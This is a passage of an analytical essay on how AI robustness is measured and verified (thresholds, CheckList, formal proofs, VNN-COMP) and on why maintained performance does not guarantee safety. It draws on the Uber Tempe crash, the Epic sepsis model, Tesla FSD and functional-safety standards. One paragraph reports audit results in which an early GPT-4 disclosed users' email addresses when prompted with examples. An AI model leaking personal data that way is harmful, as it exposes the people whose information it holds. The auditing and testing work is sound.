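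Chance also affects the result. If a detector finds 970 of 1,000 people in dry weather and 950 of another 1,000 in rain, the measured drop is two percentage points, but a 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.3 to 3.7 points. The 2021 overview calls for a statistical test before deciding whether a system is robust enough. The draft uses a simpler rule, under which a system passes if the *measured* drop is below the threshold. Read literally, this rule would let a detector pass because of a lucky sample.

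A more serious weakness remains even with perfect data. Suppose model A finds 95% of pedestrians in dry weather and 80% in rain, while model B finds 82% and 78%.

| | Dry | Rain | Drop | Five-point threshold |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model A | 95% | 80% | 15 points | Fails |
| Model B | 82% | 78% | 4 points | Passes |

Only B is robust by this test, but A detects more pedestrians in both conditions, so pedestrians should prefer A. If a carmaker chose B because it passed, its cars would miss 13 more pedestrians in every hundred on dry days and two more on wet days.

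A's steep fall still matters. If the test stopped at moderate rain, engineers would want to check whether A does worse than B in a downpour. But they can't choose between the models based on the drop alone. They also need a minimum level of performance for each condition. If the requirement were 79% in rain, A would pass and B would fail, and if it were 90%, both would fail.

*Rethinking Robustness in Machine Learning* criticises the general practice of measuring robustness through task metrics such as accuracy as lacking a theoretical justification. It proposes a different measure derived from a theory of model validation called posterior agreement. A better measure could separate robustness more cleanly from accuracy, but a buyer choosing between A and B would still need to check accuracy to know how many people each misses.

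### Counting failures on targeted tests

When testers understand a perturbation well enough to reproduce it, they can check the system's response case by case. CheckList, a method for testing language software, works this way. In one test, a program swaps two neighbouring letters in a sentence to imitate a typing error and checks whether the system's output stays the same. Another test adds a random web address to a social media post, which should not affect the system's judgement of the post's mood. Other tests check the direction of a change. If the program adds a cheerful phrase to a review, the system's confidence that the review is positive should not fall by more than a set amount.

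The tester compares the resulting failure rate with a threshold. Many of these tests don't require correct answers, because they compare the system's output only with its own earlier output. A carmaker can therefore run them on millions of unlabelled photographs.

The same feature is also the method's main weakness, because a detector can be consistently wrong and still pass. For example, it passes if it overlooks a man in a dark coat both before and after the program adds rain. The method also counts a changed answer as a failure when the change is an improvement. Suppose a tester adds rain to 1,000 photographs with one pedestrian in each, and the detector loses 25 people it had found but finds 15 it had missed. Its answer has changed in 40 cases, a failure rate of 4%, but the share of pedestrians it finds has fallen by only one percentage point. The failure rate is more useful for spotting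 erratic behaviour, while the fall in performance better reflects how many people the detector misses overall.

Under the draft, robustness can also come from organisational measures. If a car is supposed to hand control to its driver in fog, the tester can measure how reliably the system recognises fog instead of how well it detects people in fog. The result does not show whether the driver takes over in time.

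### Estimating the probability of a failure

Testers who do not know which perturbations will cause errors can try many at random. They take a photograph that the detector gets right, generate many slightly altered versions and estimate how often the detector gets them wrong. The system counts as robust if the estimated probability of error is below a threshold set beforehand.

Random sampling takes too long to measure rare failures. If one alteration in a million makes the detector miss a person, testers need about a million attempts to see it happen once. Multi-level splitting shortens the search. The software keeps the tenth of the altered images that bring the detector closest to a miss, creates variations of those, and again keeps the closest tenth. If the images kept in the sixth round are all misses, the estimated probability is one tenth to the sixth power, or one in a million.

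The estimate depends on how the software generates alterations. Evenly scattered noise and streaks of rain can give very different probabilities of failure for the same photograph. Failures can exist even when the estimated probability is low, and an attacker who finds the one harmful alteration in a million can use it every time. These methods can explore widely and produce examples of failure but, as the drafters acknowledge, they give no guarantee.

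Some methods in this part of the draft treat confident, steady predictions as a sign of robustness. This seems the weakest approach. Freiesleben and Grote cite a case in which noise invisible to humans led a model to classify moles as malignant with high confidence. A test based on confidence alone would have counted those answers as evidence of robustness. The draft is more careful about two other families of measures, which estimate the smallest harmful perturbation or examine the geometry of a network's outputs, and recommends them only for comparing networks with one another.

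### Proving robustness

A formal proof covers every perturbation in a stated set, including those nobody has tried. 24029-2 describes three steps. Engineers first write the network as a mathematical function. They then state a requirement, for example that a photograph of a car must still be labelled "car" when rotated by any angle up to five degrees. Finally, a program tries to prove that the network meets the requirement, and returns a proof, a counterexample or no conclusion.

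A toy network shows why the last outcome is common. Let *x* be the brightness of one pixel. The network calculates two internal values, *a* = *x* and *b* = *x* − 0.1, and reports a person if *a* − *b* is above zero. The difference is always 0.1, so the network always reports a person. Suppose a program must prove this for every brightness between 0.5 and 0.9, but tracks only the range of each value. It calculates that *a* lies between 0.5 and 0.9, and *b* between 0.4 and 0.8. These ranges allow *a* to be 0.5 while *b* is 0.8, which would give −0.3 and a missed person. The program has therefore found neither a proof nor a real counterexample.

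The program can complete the proof by dividing the range of *x* into eight parts, each 0.05 wide. In the first part, *a* is at least 0.5 and *b* is at most 0.45, so the difference is at least 0.05. The other seven parts give the same minimum. This takes eight calculations for one pixel, but it would take more than a billion for ten pixels, each divided into eight. Real verification programs avoid much of this splitting by tracking how internal values depend on one another, but they still often run out of time.

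Wang and colleagues explain that verification gives a lower bound on the perturbation a network can withstand, and an attack gives an upper bound. If a program proves that a detector's answer holds when every colour value shifts by up to two steps out of 255, and an attacker changes the answer with a shift of five, the true limit is between two and five.

Most proofs are local, meaning they apply only to variations of one photograph, so a proof about the woman on the crossing does not cover the man behind her. Global proofs cover all permitted inputs, but someone must describe those inputs mathematically. ISO/IEC 24029-2 gives aircraft collision avoidance as a suitable case, because each input has a clear physical meaning. An earlier draft of the same document (ISO/IEC, 2022) states that a criterion for stable output should hold across a domain and not just for a set of examples. For photographs,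 that domain is usually a small neighbourhood around each example.

A proof of stability does not show that the answer is right, either. If a detector misses a person, a program may well prove that it would also miss her under every slight change of lighting. Researchers therefore report certified accuracy, the share of test images for which a network's answer is both correct and proved stable.

### How large a network can be

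An annual competition tracks what verification programs can do. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reported eight teams. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) listed 13 programs and 3,618 problems. The developers of vibecheck, which came second in 2026, had an AI coding agent do most of the work, directing it over two months.

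The networks ranged from about 100 parameters, or adjustable numbers, to 138 million. The largest was VGG16, an image classifier, for which the organisers set 18 problems. Some allowed a change to a single pixel, and others to all 150,528 colour values. Competitors attempted problems on networks of these sizes but did not necessarily prove results for them.

The number of parameters is also a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify, because the difficulty depends heavily on how many inputs may vary. One set of problems included networks with up to 67 million parameters but only two inputs. Vision transformers, a newer type of image network, are so hard to verify that the team supplying them cut them down to two or three layers and fewer than 80,000 parameters. Even on unaltered images, these small versions were right only about 60% of the time.

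Kaulen's contribution to the competition shows more clearly what programs can prove. He trained six image classifiers with methods intended to make proof possible, then ran the verification program that later won in 2026, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. Four of his results follow, as shares of 10,000 test images.

| Network and image collection | Largest shift per colour value | Correct on unaltered images | Correct and proved stable | Out of time |
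| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Seven layers, CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| Seven layers, wide, CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |
| Seven layers, wide, CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 57.7% | 34.6% | 1.3% |
| Seven layers, wide, TinyImageNet | 1/255 | 41.9% | 28.4% | 4.0% |

CIFAR-10 consists of tiny pictures in ten categories, and TinyImageNet has 200 categories. A shift of 2/255 is too small for most people to notice, but the program could confirm the first network's answers for only about two thirds of the images. Another 6.6% remained undecided, which leaves about 11% that the network classified correctly but for which the program presumably found a harmful change.

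The undecided cases can affect which network ranks higher. The wide network in the second row has the lower certified accuracy, 60.3% against 66.0%. If all its undecided images were stable, its score would rise to 74.6%, above the 72.6% that the first network could reach. A faster program might therefore reverse the ranking without any change to either network.

The third row shows a trade-off between robustness and accuracy. Kaulen trained that network to withstand shifts four times as large, and it classifies only 57.7% of unaltered images correctly. Like model B, it starts with low accuracy but loses comparatively little when the images are altered.

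A proof's reliability also depends on the program that produced it and on how that program handles numbers. Verification programs can contain bugs, so the organisers included artificial problems with known answers and deducted 150 points for a wrong result, against ten points for a right one. Many programs treat numbers as exact, but computers round them. Rounding can affect whether a borderline case counts as a failure, so the organisers tightened their rules on counterexamples in 2026. The same problem arises in a car when engineers move a network to a cheaper chip that stores numbers less precisely. The draft of 24029-3 recommends a new assessment when this happens.

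### From artificial corruption to natural change

Much of this testing uses artificial changes, because software can apply them easily and in exact amounts. Wang and colleagues use the term "corruption robustness" for resistance to unintended changes such as blur, noise, snow or altered brightness. Testers usually measure it on benchmarks (shared test collections) of altered images. Other benchmarks use natural changes. WILDS, for example, contains data that differ because they come from different places or groups. Buyers usually care about natural change, so it matters whether a system that scores well on artificial corruption also performs well under natural change.

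Two medical cases that Freiesleben and Grote cite suggest that whether a test with artificially corrupted images reveals a model's weakness depends on the kind of weakness. Clinics in Thailand tried a system that had matched certified eye specialists in diagnosing diabetic eye disease, but it could not grade many of their images because staff had taken them in poor light. A test with artificially darkened images might well have revealed the problem. Another model, for diagnosing pneumonia, relied on incidental features of its X-rays, such as hooks at the edges of the images. Adding blur or noise would probably have left the hooks recognisable, so the model could have passed a corruption test and still failed at a hospital whose images had no hooks.

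Researchers have tried to prove robustness to more natural changes. One set of problems in the 2026 competition concerns a camera moving in a room, with images computed from a detailed three-dimensional scan. The camera moves in realistic ways, but the movements are unrealistically small, typically a hundredth of a millimetre. Another set uses a second neural network, trained to distort handwritten digits in a lifelike way, and requires a proof that covers a whole range of its distortions. Such a proof applies to real handwriting only to the extent that the second network imitates real variation accurately.

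Testing a network on road signs from different countries directly measures its robustness to natural change. Eraşcu and Postovan trained compact networks on German signs and also tested two of them on Belgian and Chinese signs. Ladner and colleagues reproduce the results.

| Image size | German signs | Belgian signs | Chinese signs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 64 × 64 pixels | 96.5% | 88.2% | 81.5% |
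| 48 × 48 pixels | 95.3% | 87.8% | 83.9% |

The network for larger images loses 8.3 points in Belgium, and the other loses 7.5. With a threshold of eight points, only the second would count as robust to Belgian signs, although the first recognises more signs in both countries. This is a real example of the problem with models A and B. In China, however, the second network has both the smaller drop and the higher accuracy, so the system with the smaller drop is sometimes the better one.

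The drops reflect a change in the types of sign tested as well as the change of country. The German test covers 43 types, the Belgian one only the 23 that the two collections share, and the Chinese one only 15. If the shared types are easier to recognise than the rest, the losses due to the change of country are larger than the measured drops.

For the competition, Eraşcu and Postovan also supplied problems about artificial changes to the German signs. They chose three photographs for each of three networks and asked whether the network's classification would stay the same if every colour value shifted by between one and 15 steps. Proving this in every case would cover only such changes to nine German photographs, and would give a driver in Brussels no reason to expect accuracy above 88%.

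## Does maintained performance make people safe?

Road-sign tests and formal proofs show how much of its performance a system keeps. In TR 24028, ISO/IEC go on from there to a conclusion about people. Written out in steps, their argument is:

1. The system does what its developers intended.
2. It keeps doing so when conditions vary.
3. Therefore its stakeholders are safe.

Steps 1 and 2 aren't about harm, so step 3 needs further premises. The behaviour the developers intended must be safe, the metric must track harm so that a steady score means a steady risk, and the tests must cover the people at risk.

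Maintained performance can keep people safe if the performance is good enough to begin with. Suppose a warehouse robot's developers intend it to stop whenever a person comes within two metres. Testers count how often it fails to stop, in the only building where it will work and with everyone who works there. If it fails once in a million approaches in bright light and no more often in dim light, the staff have good reason to feel safe. A robot that failed once in ten approaches under any lighting would be just as robust, but it would be dangerous to go near.

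### When the design itself is unsafe

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, has long argued that reliability and safety are different properties. The web page *Is There a Direct Correlation Between Reliability & Safety?* quotes the central claim of her book *Engineering a Safer World*: "High reliability is neither necessary nor sufficient for safety." She argues that safety is a property of a whole system, not of its components. A brake is reliable if it does what its specification requires, but whether anyone gets hurt also depends on the rest of the car, the road and the people on it.

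One of the book's examples is the Mars Polar Lander, a spacecraft that NASA lost in 1999. The most likely explanation is that the jolt of the legs unfolding during the descent produced a brief signal in the leg sensors. Such noise was normal. The software treated the signal as a touchdown, in line with its requirements, and shut down the engines while the craft was still in the air. The legs and the software had both worked to specification. (Nobody was on board, but the definition of harm in TR 24028 includes damage to property.)

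Much of Leveson's argument about reliability also applies to robustness. If the lander's software had behaved just as consistently in dust and extreme cold, it would have cut the engines in those conditions too. Software that was also robust to the false signal might have ignored it and saved the craft. But someone would have had to put that signal on the list of perturbations, and anyone who knew enough to do that could also have corrected the requirements.

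A better objection to Leveson's claim comes from a mailing-list exchange, *Relationship of reliability and safety*, in which one participant pointed out that a single counterexample is enough to refute a claim about all possible systems. Such a counterexample leaves open whether reliability usually helps. It often does. If two versions of a car differ only in how many pedestrians they overlook, the version that overlooks fewer will presumably hit fewer. Leveson's own *White Paper on Approaches to Safety Engineering* (2003) treats reliability engineering as one of three general approaches to safety and discusses which industries each suits. Her argument therefore rules out the stronger wording in TR 24028, that proper operation "leads to" safety, but is compatible with the weaker wording, that it "is directly related" to safety.

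*Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) extended the argument to people at work. Most organisations exist for some purpose other than safety, so employees who reliably do what their managers want can still make an accident more likely. Before the loss of the space shuttle Columbia, for example, NASA gave its shuttle staff screensavers that counted down to a launch for the International Space Station. According to the paper, this reinforced the message that the schedule mattered more than other goals, even if managers said safety came first.

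#### The Tempe crash

One night in March 2018, a test car operated by Uber struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The road was dry and lit by street lamps, and the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found no mechanical defect that could have affected the car. There was also no rain, glare or dirt on a lens, which are conditions that a robustness test can imitate.

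The car was travelling at 72 kilometres an hour when its automated driving system first detected the woman, 5.6 seconds before the impact. The system classified her as a vehicle, then as an unknown object and as a bicyclist. It kept tracking her but never predicted her path correctly. It determined that a collision was imminent only 1.2 seconds before the impact, when braking could no longer prevent it. Uber had designed the system not to brake in an emergency if braking could only make a crash less severe, and relied on the operator to take over. The operator was streaming a television show on her phone and looked up about a second before the car hit the woman at 63 kilometres an hour.

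Braking would still have helped. By a rough calculation, if the car had begun to brake hard half a second after that last warning, slowing by 7 metres per second every second, it would have reached her at about 42 kilometres an hour, with less than half the kinetic energy it had before braking.

The intended behaviour itself was therefore unsafe, and the NTSB found that this part of the design had increased the risk of testing on public roads. A robustness test would not have exposed the problem, because a car that withheld emergency braking in sunshine, rain and fog would have maintained its intended behaviour.

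The system's performance was also poor, and better performance might well have saved the woman. According to Fortune (2019), Uber told the investigators that its revised software would have identified her and started braking more than four seconds before the original impact. The claim is Uber's own, but it is plausible, because a car at 72 kilometres an hour travels about 80 metres in four seconds and needs less than half that distance to stop.

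The NTSB put more weight on the safeguards around the software. People expect a system under development to fail sometimes, so the danger depends on those safeguards. Uber had switched off the collision warning and automatic braking that Volvo had built into the car, without fully replacing them. Less than five months before the crash, it had also cut the operators in each car from two to one, Fortune reported. The investigators concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid hitting the woman or at least to soften the impact.

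### When the score stays the same and the risk rises

Suppose testers show a pedestrian detector 1,000 scenes in clear weather and 1,000 in rain. In each set, 100 scenes contain one pedestrian and 900 contain none. The testers measure accuracy, the share of scenes that the detector gets right:

accuracy = 1 − (misses + false alarms) / 1,000

| | Clear weather | Rain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pedestrians missed | 10 | 40 |
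| False alarms | 40 | 10 |
| Accuracy | 95% | 95% |
| Share of pedestrians missed | 10% | 40% |
| Share of alarms that are correct | 69% | 86% |

Accuracy is the same in rain, so the detector is perfectly robust to rain by this metric, even with a tolerance threshold of zero. Yet a pedestrian is four times as likely to go undetected. Tracking the share of alarms that are correct would not reveal the danger either, because that share improves.

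Rain could easily produce this pattern. Many detectors give every scene a score and raise an alarm if the score exceeds a cut-off. If rain blurs the picture and lowers every score, shadows cause fewer false alarms, but the detector also misses more people.

Accuracy hides the change because it counts a miss and a false alarm as equally bad. To put a price on each, let a miss count *w* times as much as a false alarm:

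cost = *w* × misses + false alarms

If *w* is 1, the cost is 50 in both kinds of weather. If *w* is 100, it rises almost fourfold, from 1,040 to 4,010. A switched-off detector would also count as perfectly robust by this metric, because it would raise no alarms, get all 900 empty scenes right and score 90% in every kind of weather.

Counting misses separately solves the problem in this example, and any competent tester would do that. Choosing *w* is harder, because false alarms can hurt people as well. When a car brakes hard for a shadow, the driver behind may run into it. In July 2026 the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) closed an investigation into unexpected braking by 695,000 Teslas, citing the low demonstrated hazard, according to Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026). That judgement was based on the evidence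 about those cars, so it doesn't give a general value for *w*, which would be different on a busy motorway and on a quiet street outside a school.

The miss rate does not track harm exactly either. Overlooking someone on a distant pavement for a tenth of a second is harmless, but detecting someone in the road a second late can be fatal. The miss rate also depends on what testers count as a detection. The Tempe car registered the woman as an object 5.6 seconds before impact, so she would have counted as detected under a test that accepted any object, but as missed under one that required the label "pedestrian". Neither result would have shown that the system could not predict where she was going.

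Auditors of other kinds of AI face the same problem. Galdon Clavell, Accuosto and Gohar (2026), in *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy*, applied their grading method to published test results for an early version of GPT-4, a language model from 2023. The tests measured how often the model disclosed an email address that a user had given it. The rate was 0% when the prompt contained no examples of such disclosure, 51% with one example and 84% with three. The average, 45%, doesn't describe any of the three situations. Galdon Clavell and colleagues instead grade by the worst result, and they gave this model an E, the lowest grade.

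They also give the same rate a different meaning depending on how the leak comes about. A disclosure rate has to reach 60% before it falls into their most severe band if users entered the information themselves. The limit is only 30% if the model repeats personal data from its training, because the people concerned may have no idea that the model holds them. The two limits are provisional and rest on the auditors' judgement. Some judgement of this kind is unavoidable, though, because a rate alone doesn't show how badly anyone is affected. (Loss of privacy is also not harm in the sense of TR 24028.)

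### When the tests leave people out

The woman in Tempe was crossing away from any crosswalk, in violation of Arizona law. In its summary of the investigators' findings, the trade publication Smart Cities Dive wrote that Uber had not programmed the car to react to jaywalkers. If Uber had tested its system only at marked crossings, the results could have been excellent in any weather, but they would not have applied to her.

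Pedestrians were predictable there. The nearest crosswalk was about 115 metres away, and a brick pattern on the central reservation looked like a path to the place where she crossed, although signs directed people to the crosswalk. At the NTSB's request, the city later counted 66 pedestrians in a day along some 150 metres of the road, though a musical event nearby may have raised the count considerably. After the crash, the city replaced the bricks with rocks that are hard to walk on.

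People can also be included in the tests and still barely affect the result. Suppose, with invented figures, that one pedestrian in a hundred uses a wheelchair, and that rain makes the detector miss every wheelchair user but nobody else. Its overall detection rate falls by at most one percentage point, so it passes a test that allows a drop of two, even though it detects no wheelchair users in the rain. The average over pedestrians is accurate, but TR 24028 draws a conclusion about stakeholders, and each of them faces their own risk rather than the average.

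#### The Epic sepsis model

In one well-known medical case, a system's reported performance did not carry over to new patients. Epic, an American company that sells patient-record software to hospitals, also sold them a model that estimated each patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) checked the model against the records of 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan.

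They used a standard measure, the probability that the model gives a patient with sepsis a higher score than a patient without it. Guessing would give 0.5. Epic reported values between 0.76 and 0.83, but in Michigan the value was 0.63. At the alert setting that Wong and colleagues examined, the model missed 1,709 of the 2,552 patients with sepsis (67%), even though it would have raised an alert for 18% of all hospital stays.

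The main mistake here was assuming that the earlier tests covered the people at risk. Hospitals differ in their patients, how they record data and how they define sepsis, so a figure from one group of hospitals was weak evidence about another.

The choice of metric also mattered. Wong and colleagues' figures imply that the model was right about roughly 80% of hospital stays, but a program that never raised an alert would have been right about 93%, because so few patients had sepsis. The researchers also looked for a benefit that accuracy doesn't measure, and found that the model flagged only 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time. Doctors had already acted on the other sepsis cases it flagged. An alert about a patient who is already being treated counts as a success in most scoring systems, but it makes that patient little safer.

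The study compared predictions with records, so it did not measure how many patients were harmed. In October 2022 the health news site STAT reported that Epic had overhauled the model. The company changed the definition of when sepsis begins and recommended that hospitals train the model on their own patients' data before using it. With that recommendation, Epic in effect admitted that the original tests did not show how well the model would work at every hospital.

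### Losing performance without hurting anyone

The other half of Leveson's claim is that a system can be safe without being reliable. The same goes for robustness, and stopping distances show why. A car travelling at speed *v* that starts to brake after a delay *t* and then slows at a steady rate *a* needs a distance of

d = v × t + v² / (2a)

If a car starts braking after a delay of half a second and slows at 7 metres per second squared, which is hard braking on a dry road, it needs about 21 metres to stop from 50 kilometres an hour and about 9 metres from 30.

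Suppose two cars can both recognise a pedestrian 80 metres away in clear weather. In fog, the first car's range falls to 18 metres and the second's to 12, so the first is more robust. If the first car keeps driving at 50 kilometres an hour, it cannot stop in time and hits the pedestrian at about 22 kilometres an hour. The second car slows to 30 and stops with almost three metres to spare. Ranking the cars by detection range would put the less safe one first.

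Dulac and colleagues describe a similar choice on aircraft carriers. In peacetime, crews fly mainly for training, so commanders can delay or cancel flights in bad weather without major consequences. Launching no aircraft that day is a complete loss of performance, but it keeps the pilots safe. In wartime, the same commanders may have to accept the risk of flying.

The example also shows that stopping protects people only if the system has somewhere safe to stop and nobody urgently needs it to continue. A car that stops in the middle lane of a foggy motorway creates a new hazard, and a ventilator that shuts itself down may kill the patient. Equipment that engineers add for protection can also cause accidents. In 1966, at the Fermi demonstration reactor in Michigan, a piece of zirconium installed as an extra safety feature broke off and blocked the flow of coolant, and part of the core melted.

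#### Tesla's cameras in fog and glare

To slow down or hand over to a driver, the system must detect that its performance has dropped. An American investigation of FSD, Tesla's "Full Self-Driving" software, centers on whether the software detects such drops. Despite its name, FSD is a driver-assistance system that needs an attentive driver at all times. Tesla began to remove radar from its cars in 2021, and FSD now relies on cameras alone.

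The first stage of the inquiry ran from October 2024 to March 2026. Its closing document, NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), lists nine crashes in conditions such as glare and airborne dust. One killed a person and another injured someone. The cameras' performance "degrades significantly" in such conditions, but the suspected defect is that FSD fails to detect the degradation and warn the driver appropriately. In the crashes the agency reviewed, the software either did not detect the problem or alerted the driver only immediately before impact.

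If the agency is right, step 2 of the argument in TR 24028 failed first, because performance fell when conditions changed. The fall became dangerous because drivers were not warned in time. Tesla could address the first failure by making the cameras better in glare, or the second by making the software recognise glare earlier, so that the driver takes over. Only the first remedy would make FSD's detection more robust, but either might have prevented some of the crashes.

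In *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a July letter to Tesla, NHTSA requests robustness figures by asking how far away the system can detect and classify objects in clear conditions, fog, smoke and glare. It also asks how much time passes between when an obstruction to visibility appears, when the system recognizes it, when it alerts the driver and when it disengages. Those intervals could matter more to a person in the road than the loss of detection range.

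The letter describes glare, fog and airborne dust as relatively common while driving, so Tesla could hardly treat them as rare cases outside the intended domain. It also notes that the drivers in the nine crashes may not have known that conditions had impaired the system, or that they were responsible for stepping in. NHTSA separately wrote that it was concerned a feature of FSD could encourage drivers to rely on it too much. The crash in Tempe had already shown that an overconfident driver is a poor safeguard.

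The nine crashes alone are not enough to calculate a crash rate. The NHTSA document warns that gaps in Tesla's data may have led to under-reporting, and the July letter asks for the miles Teslas have driven each month in each driving mode. Tesla estimated that an update to its detection of poor visibility might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it at the time, but would have made no difference in the other six.

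In March 2026 NHTSA opened an engineering analysis covering an estimated 3.2 million vehicles. According to the news site Electrek (2026), this is the last stage before the agency either closes a case or pushes for a recall. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) gave Tesla until 23 September to answer eight of the agency's questions, including those about the crashes and about an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us". The agency had not established a defect at that point.

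### Definitions that include harm

If maintained performance does not guarantee safety, one remedy is to include safety in the definition of "robust". *Safety and Robustness*, an encyclopedia entry by Hernandez-Orallo, Martinez-Plumed and colleagues for TAILOR, a European research network on trustworthy AI, does this. According to its summary, a robust system must preserve its safety under harsh conditions, but must preserve its functionality only as long as it stays safe. A car that pulls over in a cloudburst is robust by this definition because it stays safe, even though it stops functioning. It is not robust by the definition in ISO/IEC 22989, because its performance has fallen to nothing.

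The entry's definition of safety also addresses the car that stops in the middle lane. It covers how a system stops operating and what happens as a result, so a stop counts as safe only if its consequences are safe. But the entry's glossary defines robustness as the degree to which a system "functions reliably and accurately under harsh conditions". That definition leaves out harm, and the car that stops at the roadside doesn't meet it, so a reader could cite the entry for either view.

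NIST's 2023 chapter on trustworthiness takes a definition of robustness that covers only performance and adds that a robust system should also minimise potential harm to people when it operates in an unexpected setting. Uber's car would have failed that requirement. A pedestrian far from a crosswalk was an unexpected setting for its software, and the design excluded the braking that would have reduced her injuries.

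A system can minimise harm without being safe. If a car brakes as hard as it can but hits someone at 42 kilometres an hour, it may have done the least harm possible in the last second before impact, and the person may still die. In its remark, NIST doesn't specify how testers should measure potential harm, so a company that wanted to comply would have to work out its own method.

The OECD's *Robustness, security and safety (Principle 1.4)*, part of a set of principles from an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, separates robustness from safety. It defines robustness as the ability to withstand or overcome adverse conditions. It separately requires that a system not pose unreasonable safety risks, and that there be a way to override, repair or safely decommission one that risks causing undue harm. A tester can then report that a detector is robust to rain without implying that pedestrians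 are safe, and a regulator can ask about their safety separately. This makes the OECD approach seem the most useful of these, although it doesn't offer measurements either.

#### Does "proper operation" already mean safe operation?

A defender of TR 24028 could reply that the report refers to "proper operation", which means more than performance alone. Nobody would say that a car is operating properly while it runs someone over. On this reading, proper operation is safe by definition, and robustness preserves it.

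The reply makes the argument work, but only by including the conclusion in the premise. Suppose a carmaker shows that its detector finds 97 of 100 pedestrians in dry weather and 96 in rain. That is enough to call the detector robust to rain under the ordinary definition, but under the defender's reading, the carmaker must show more before it can claim proper operation. It must show that the car brakes early enough for the people it detects and that the remaining misses leave a tolerable risk. By then it has shown by other means that the car is safe, so calling the system robust adds no further evidence.

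The reply also conflicts with TR 24028, where the developers' intention is the standard. Uber's developers intended their car to leave emergencies to the operator. No doubt they also intended that nobody should get hurt, but almost every developer intends that. If the defender appealed to this broader intention, almost every accident would count as improper operation, whatever the car's specification required. Testers could no longer check for proper operation in advance, because they would have to wait and see whether anyone got hurt.

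## How do safety standards use robustness?

Safety engineers list in advance the ways a machine could hurt people, then decide what it must do to prevent each one. They consider robustness later in this process, as something that a particular safeguard may need. The general AI standards instead start from a system's performance.

### From a hazard to a failure rate

IEC 61508 is the general standard for functional safety in electrical, electronic and programmable equipment. Standards for cars, machinery and process plants build on it. Engineers who follow it first look for the hazards of a piece of equipment, such as a robot that carries pallets around a warehouse. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI systems that act in the physical world, describes what a hazard record should contain: who or what could be harmed, what conditions trigger the hazard, which signals would reveal it and how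 severe it could be. For the robot, one record might describe a worker who steps out from behind a shelf, appears in the camera image two seconds before impact and could break a leg.

The standard ranks three ways of reducing the risk. The best is a safer design, such as a lighter or slower robot. The second is guards and protective devices, and the third is warnings to users. Functional safety belongs to the second. Its basic unit is the safety function, which brings equipment into a safe state, or keeps it there, when there is a risk of a specific hazardous event. The robot's safety function is a protective stop when someone is in its path.

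Engineers then decide how dependable the function has to be. IEC 61508 defines four safety integrity levels for this. At level 2, a function in frequent or continuous use may average between one dangerous failure in ten million hours and one in a million hours (10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ per hour). At the upper limit, a robot running day and night would average one dangerous failure every 114 years, and a fleet of 1,000 would average almost nine a year.

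Suppose, with invented figures, that a company will tolerate one collision per robot in two million hours. Workers cross the robots' paths five times an hour, so a robot whose stop function has failed will soon encounter one. The function must therefore fail no more than about once in two million hours (5 × 10⁻⁷ per hour), which requires level 2.

The last task is to show that the function meets its level. For random hardware failures, such as a relay wearing out, engineers can calculate a rate from past data and add a spare relay if the rate is too high. Design mistakes, however, cause the same failure every time the same situation occurs. IEC 61508 deals with these systematic failures mostly by prescribing methods, such as tracing every requirement to the code that fulfils it, with stricter methods at higher levels.

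### Why a trained model fits badly

The main attempt to bring AI into this scheme is a technical report, ISO/IEC TR 5469, which India has adopted unchanged as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024). It explains that a trained model has no specification in the usual sense, because its training data take the place of one. Engineers can write "detect all pedestrians" as a safety goal, but they would struggle to define every kind of pedestrian, and they cannot trace requirements that have not been written down. The report's example of a difficult case is a person in a wheelchair.

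If a neural network overlooks a man in a dark coat, nothing in it has worn out as a relay might, and a second copy of the same network will overlook him too. Under IEC 61508 this is a systematic failure, and the remedy is to correct the design. But engineers can't correct one behaviour of a network separately from the rest, so reducing one risk can increase another. For example, training the network on more pictures of people in dark coats may make it better at detecting them but worse at detecting people on ladders.

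The size of the gap is easy to underestimate. A network that overlooks only one worker in 10,000 would be excellent by the standards of image recognition. At five encounters an hour, it would miss someone once every 2,000 hours, a thousand times more often than the company can accept. (Not every miss would cause a collision, since the worker may step aside.)

Some functional safety standards forbid AI. IEC 61508 mentions it only as a technique for correcting faults, and advises against that use at safety integrity level 2 and above. According to TR 5469, the entry is under review.

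### Classes of technology and levels of use

TR 5469 sorts AI by how engineers use it and by how far they can show that it has the properties needed for safety. The levels of use run from A to D. The examples in the table are invented.

| Level | Role of the AI | Example in the warehouse |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A1 | Can make decisions in the safety-related system | A network triggers the protective stop |
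| A2 | Works in that system but decides nothing, as in diagnostics | A network reports brake wear to a technician |
| B1 | Helps to develop a function that can decide automatically | A tool writes part of the stop function |
| B2 | Helps in development, without any automated decision | A tool suggests test cases |
| C | Stays outside the safety function but can affect it indirectly | A planner keeps robots out of busy aisles |
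| D | Cannot affect the safety function, because engineers have isolated it | A voice assistant runs on a separate computer |

Class I covers AI that engineers can develop and review fully under existing safety standards, such as a simple linear formula with hand-set values. Class II covers AI for which those standards are not enough alone but can be supplemented with additional methods that make them sufficient. For Class III, nobody knows a sufficient set of methods, so the report gives no way to use it at levels A to C. At level D the class makes no difference, because the existing standards cover the isolation.

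Both of the report's worked examples are at level A1 and in Class II. In one, a deep network processes camera images in a car. In the other, a network in a warehouse robot estimates distances from camera images, so that an ordinary program can stop the robot if someone is too close. Both examples list robustness as a desired property. For the robot, it appears as a question about how well the network performs despite changes caused by hardware, surroundings, altered operations or ageing. Neither example sets a limit on the effect of such changes.

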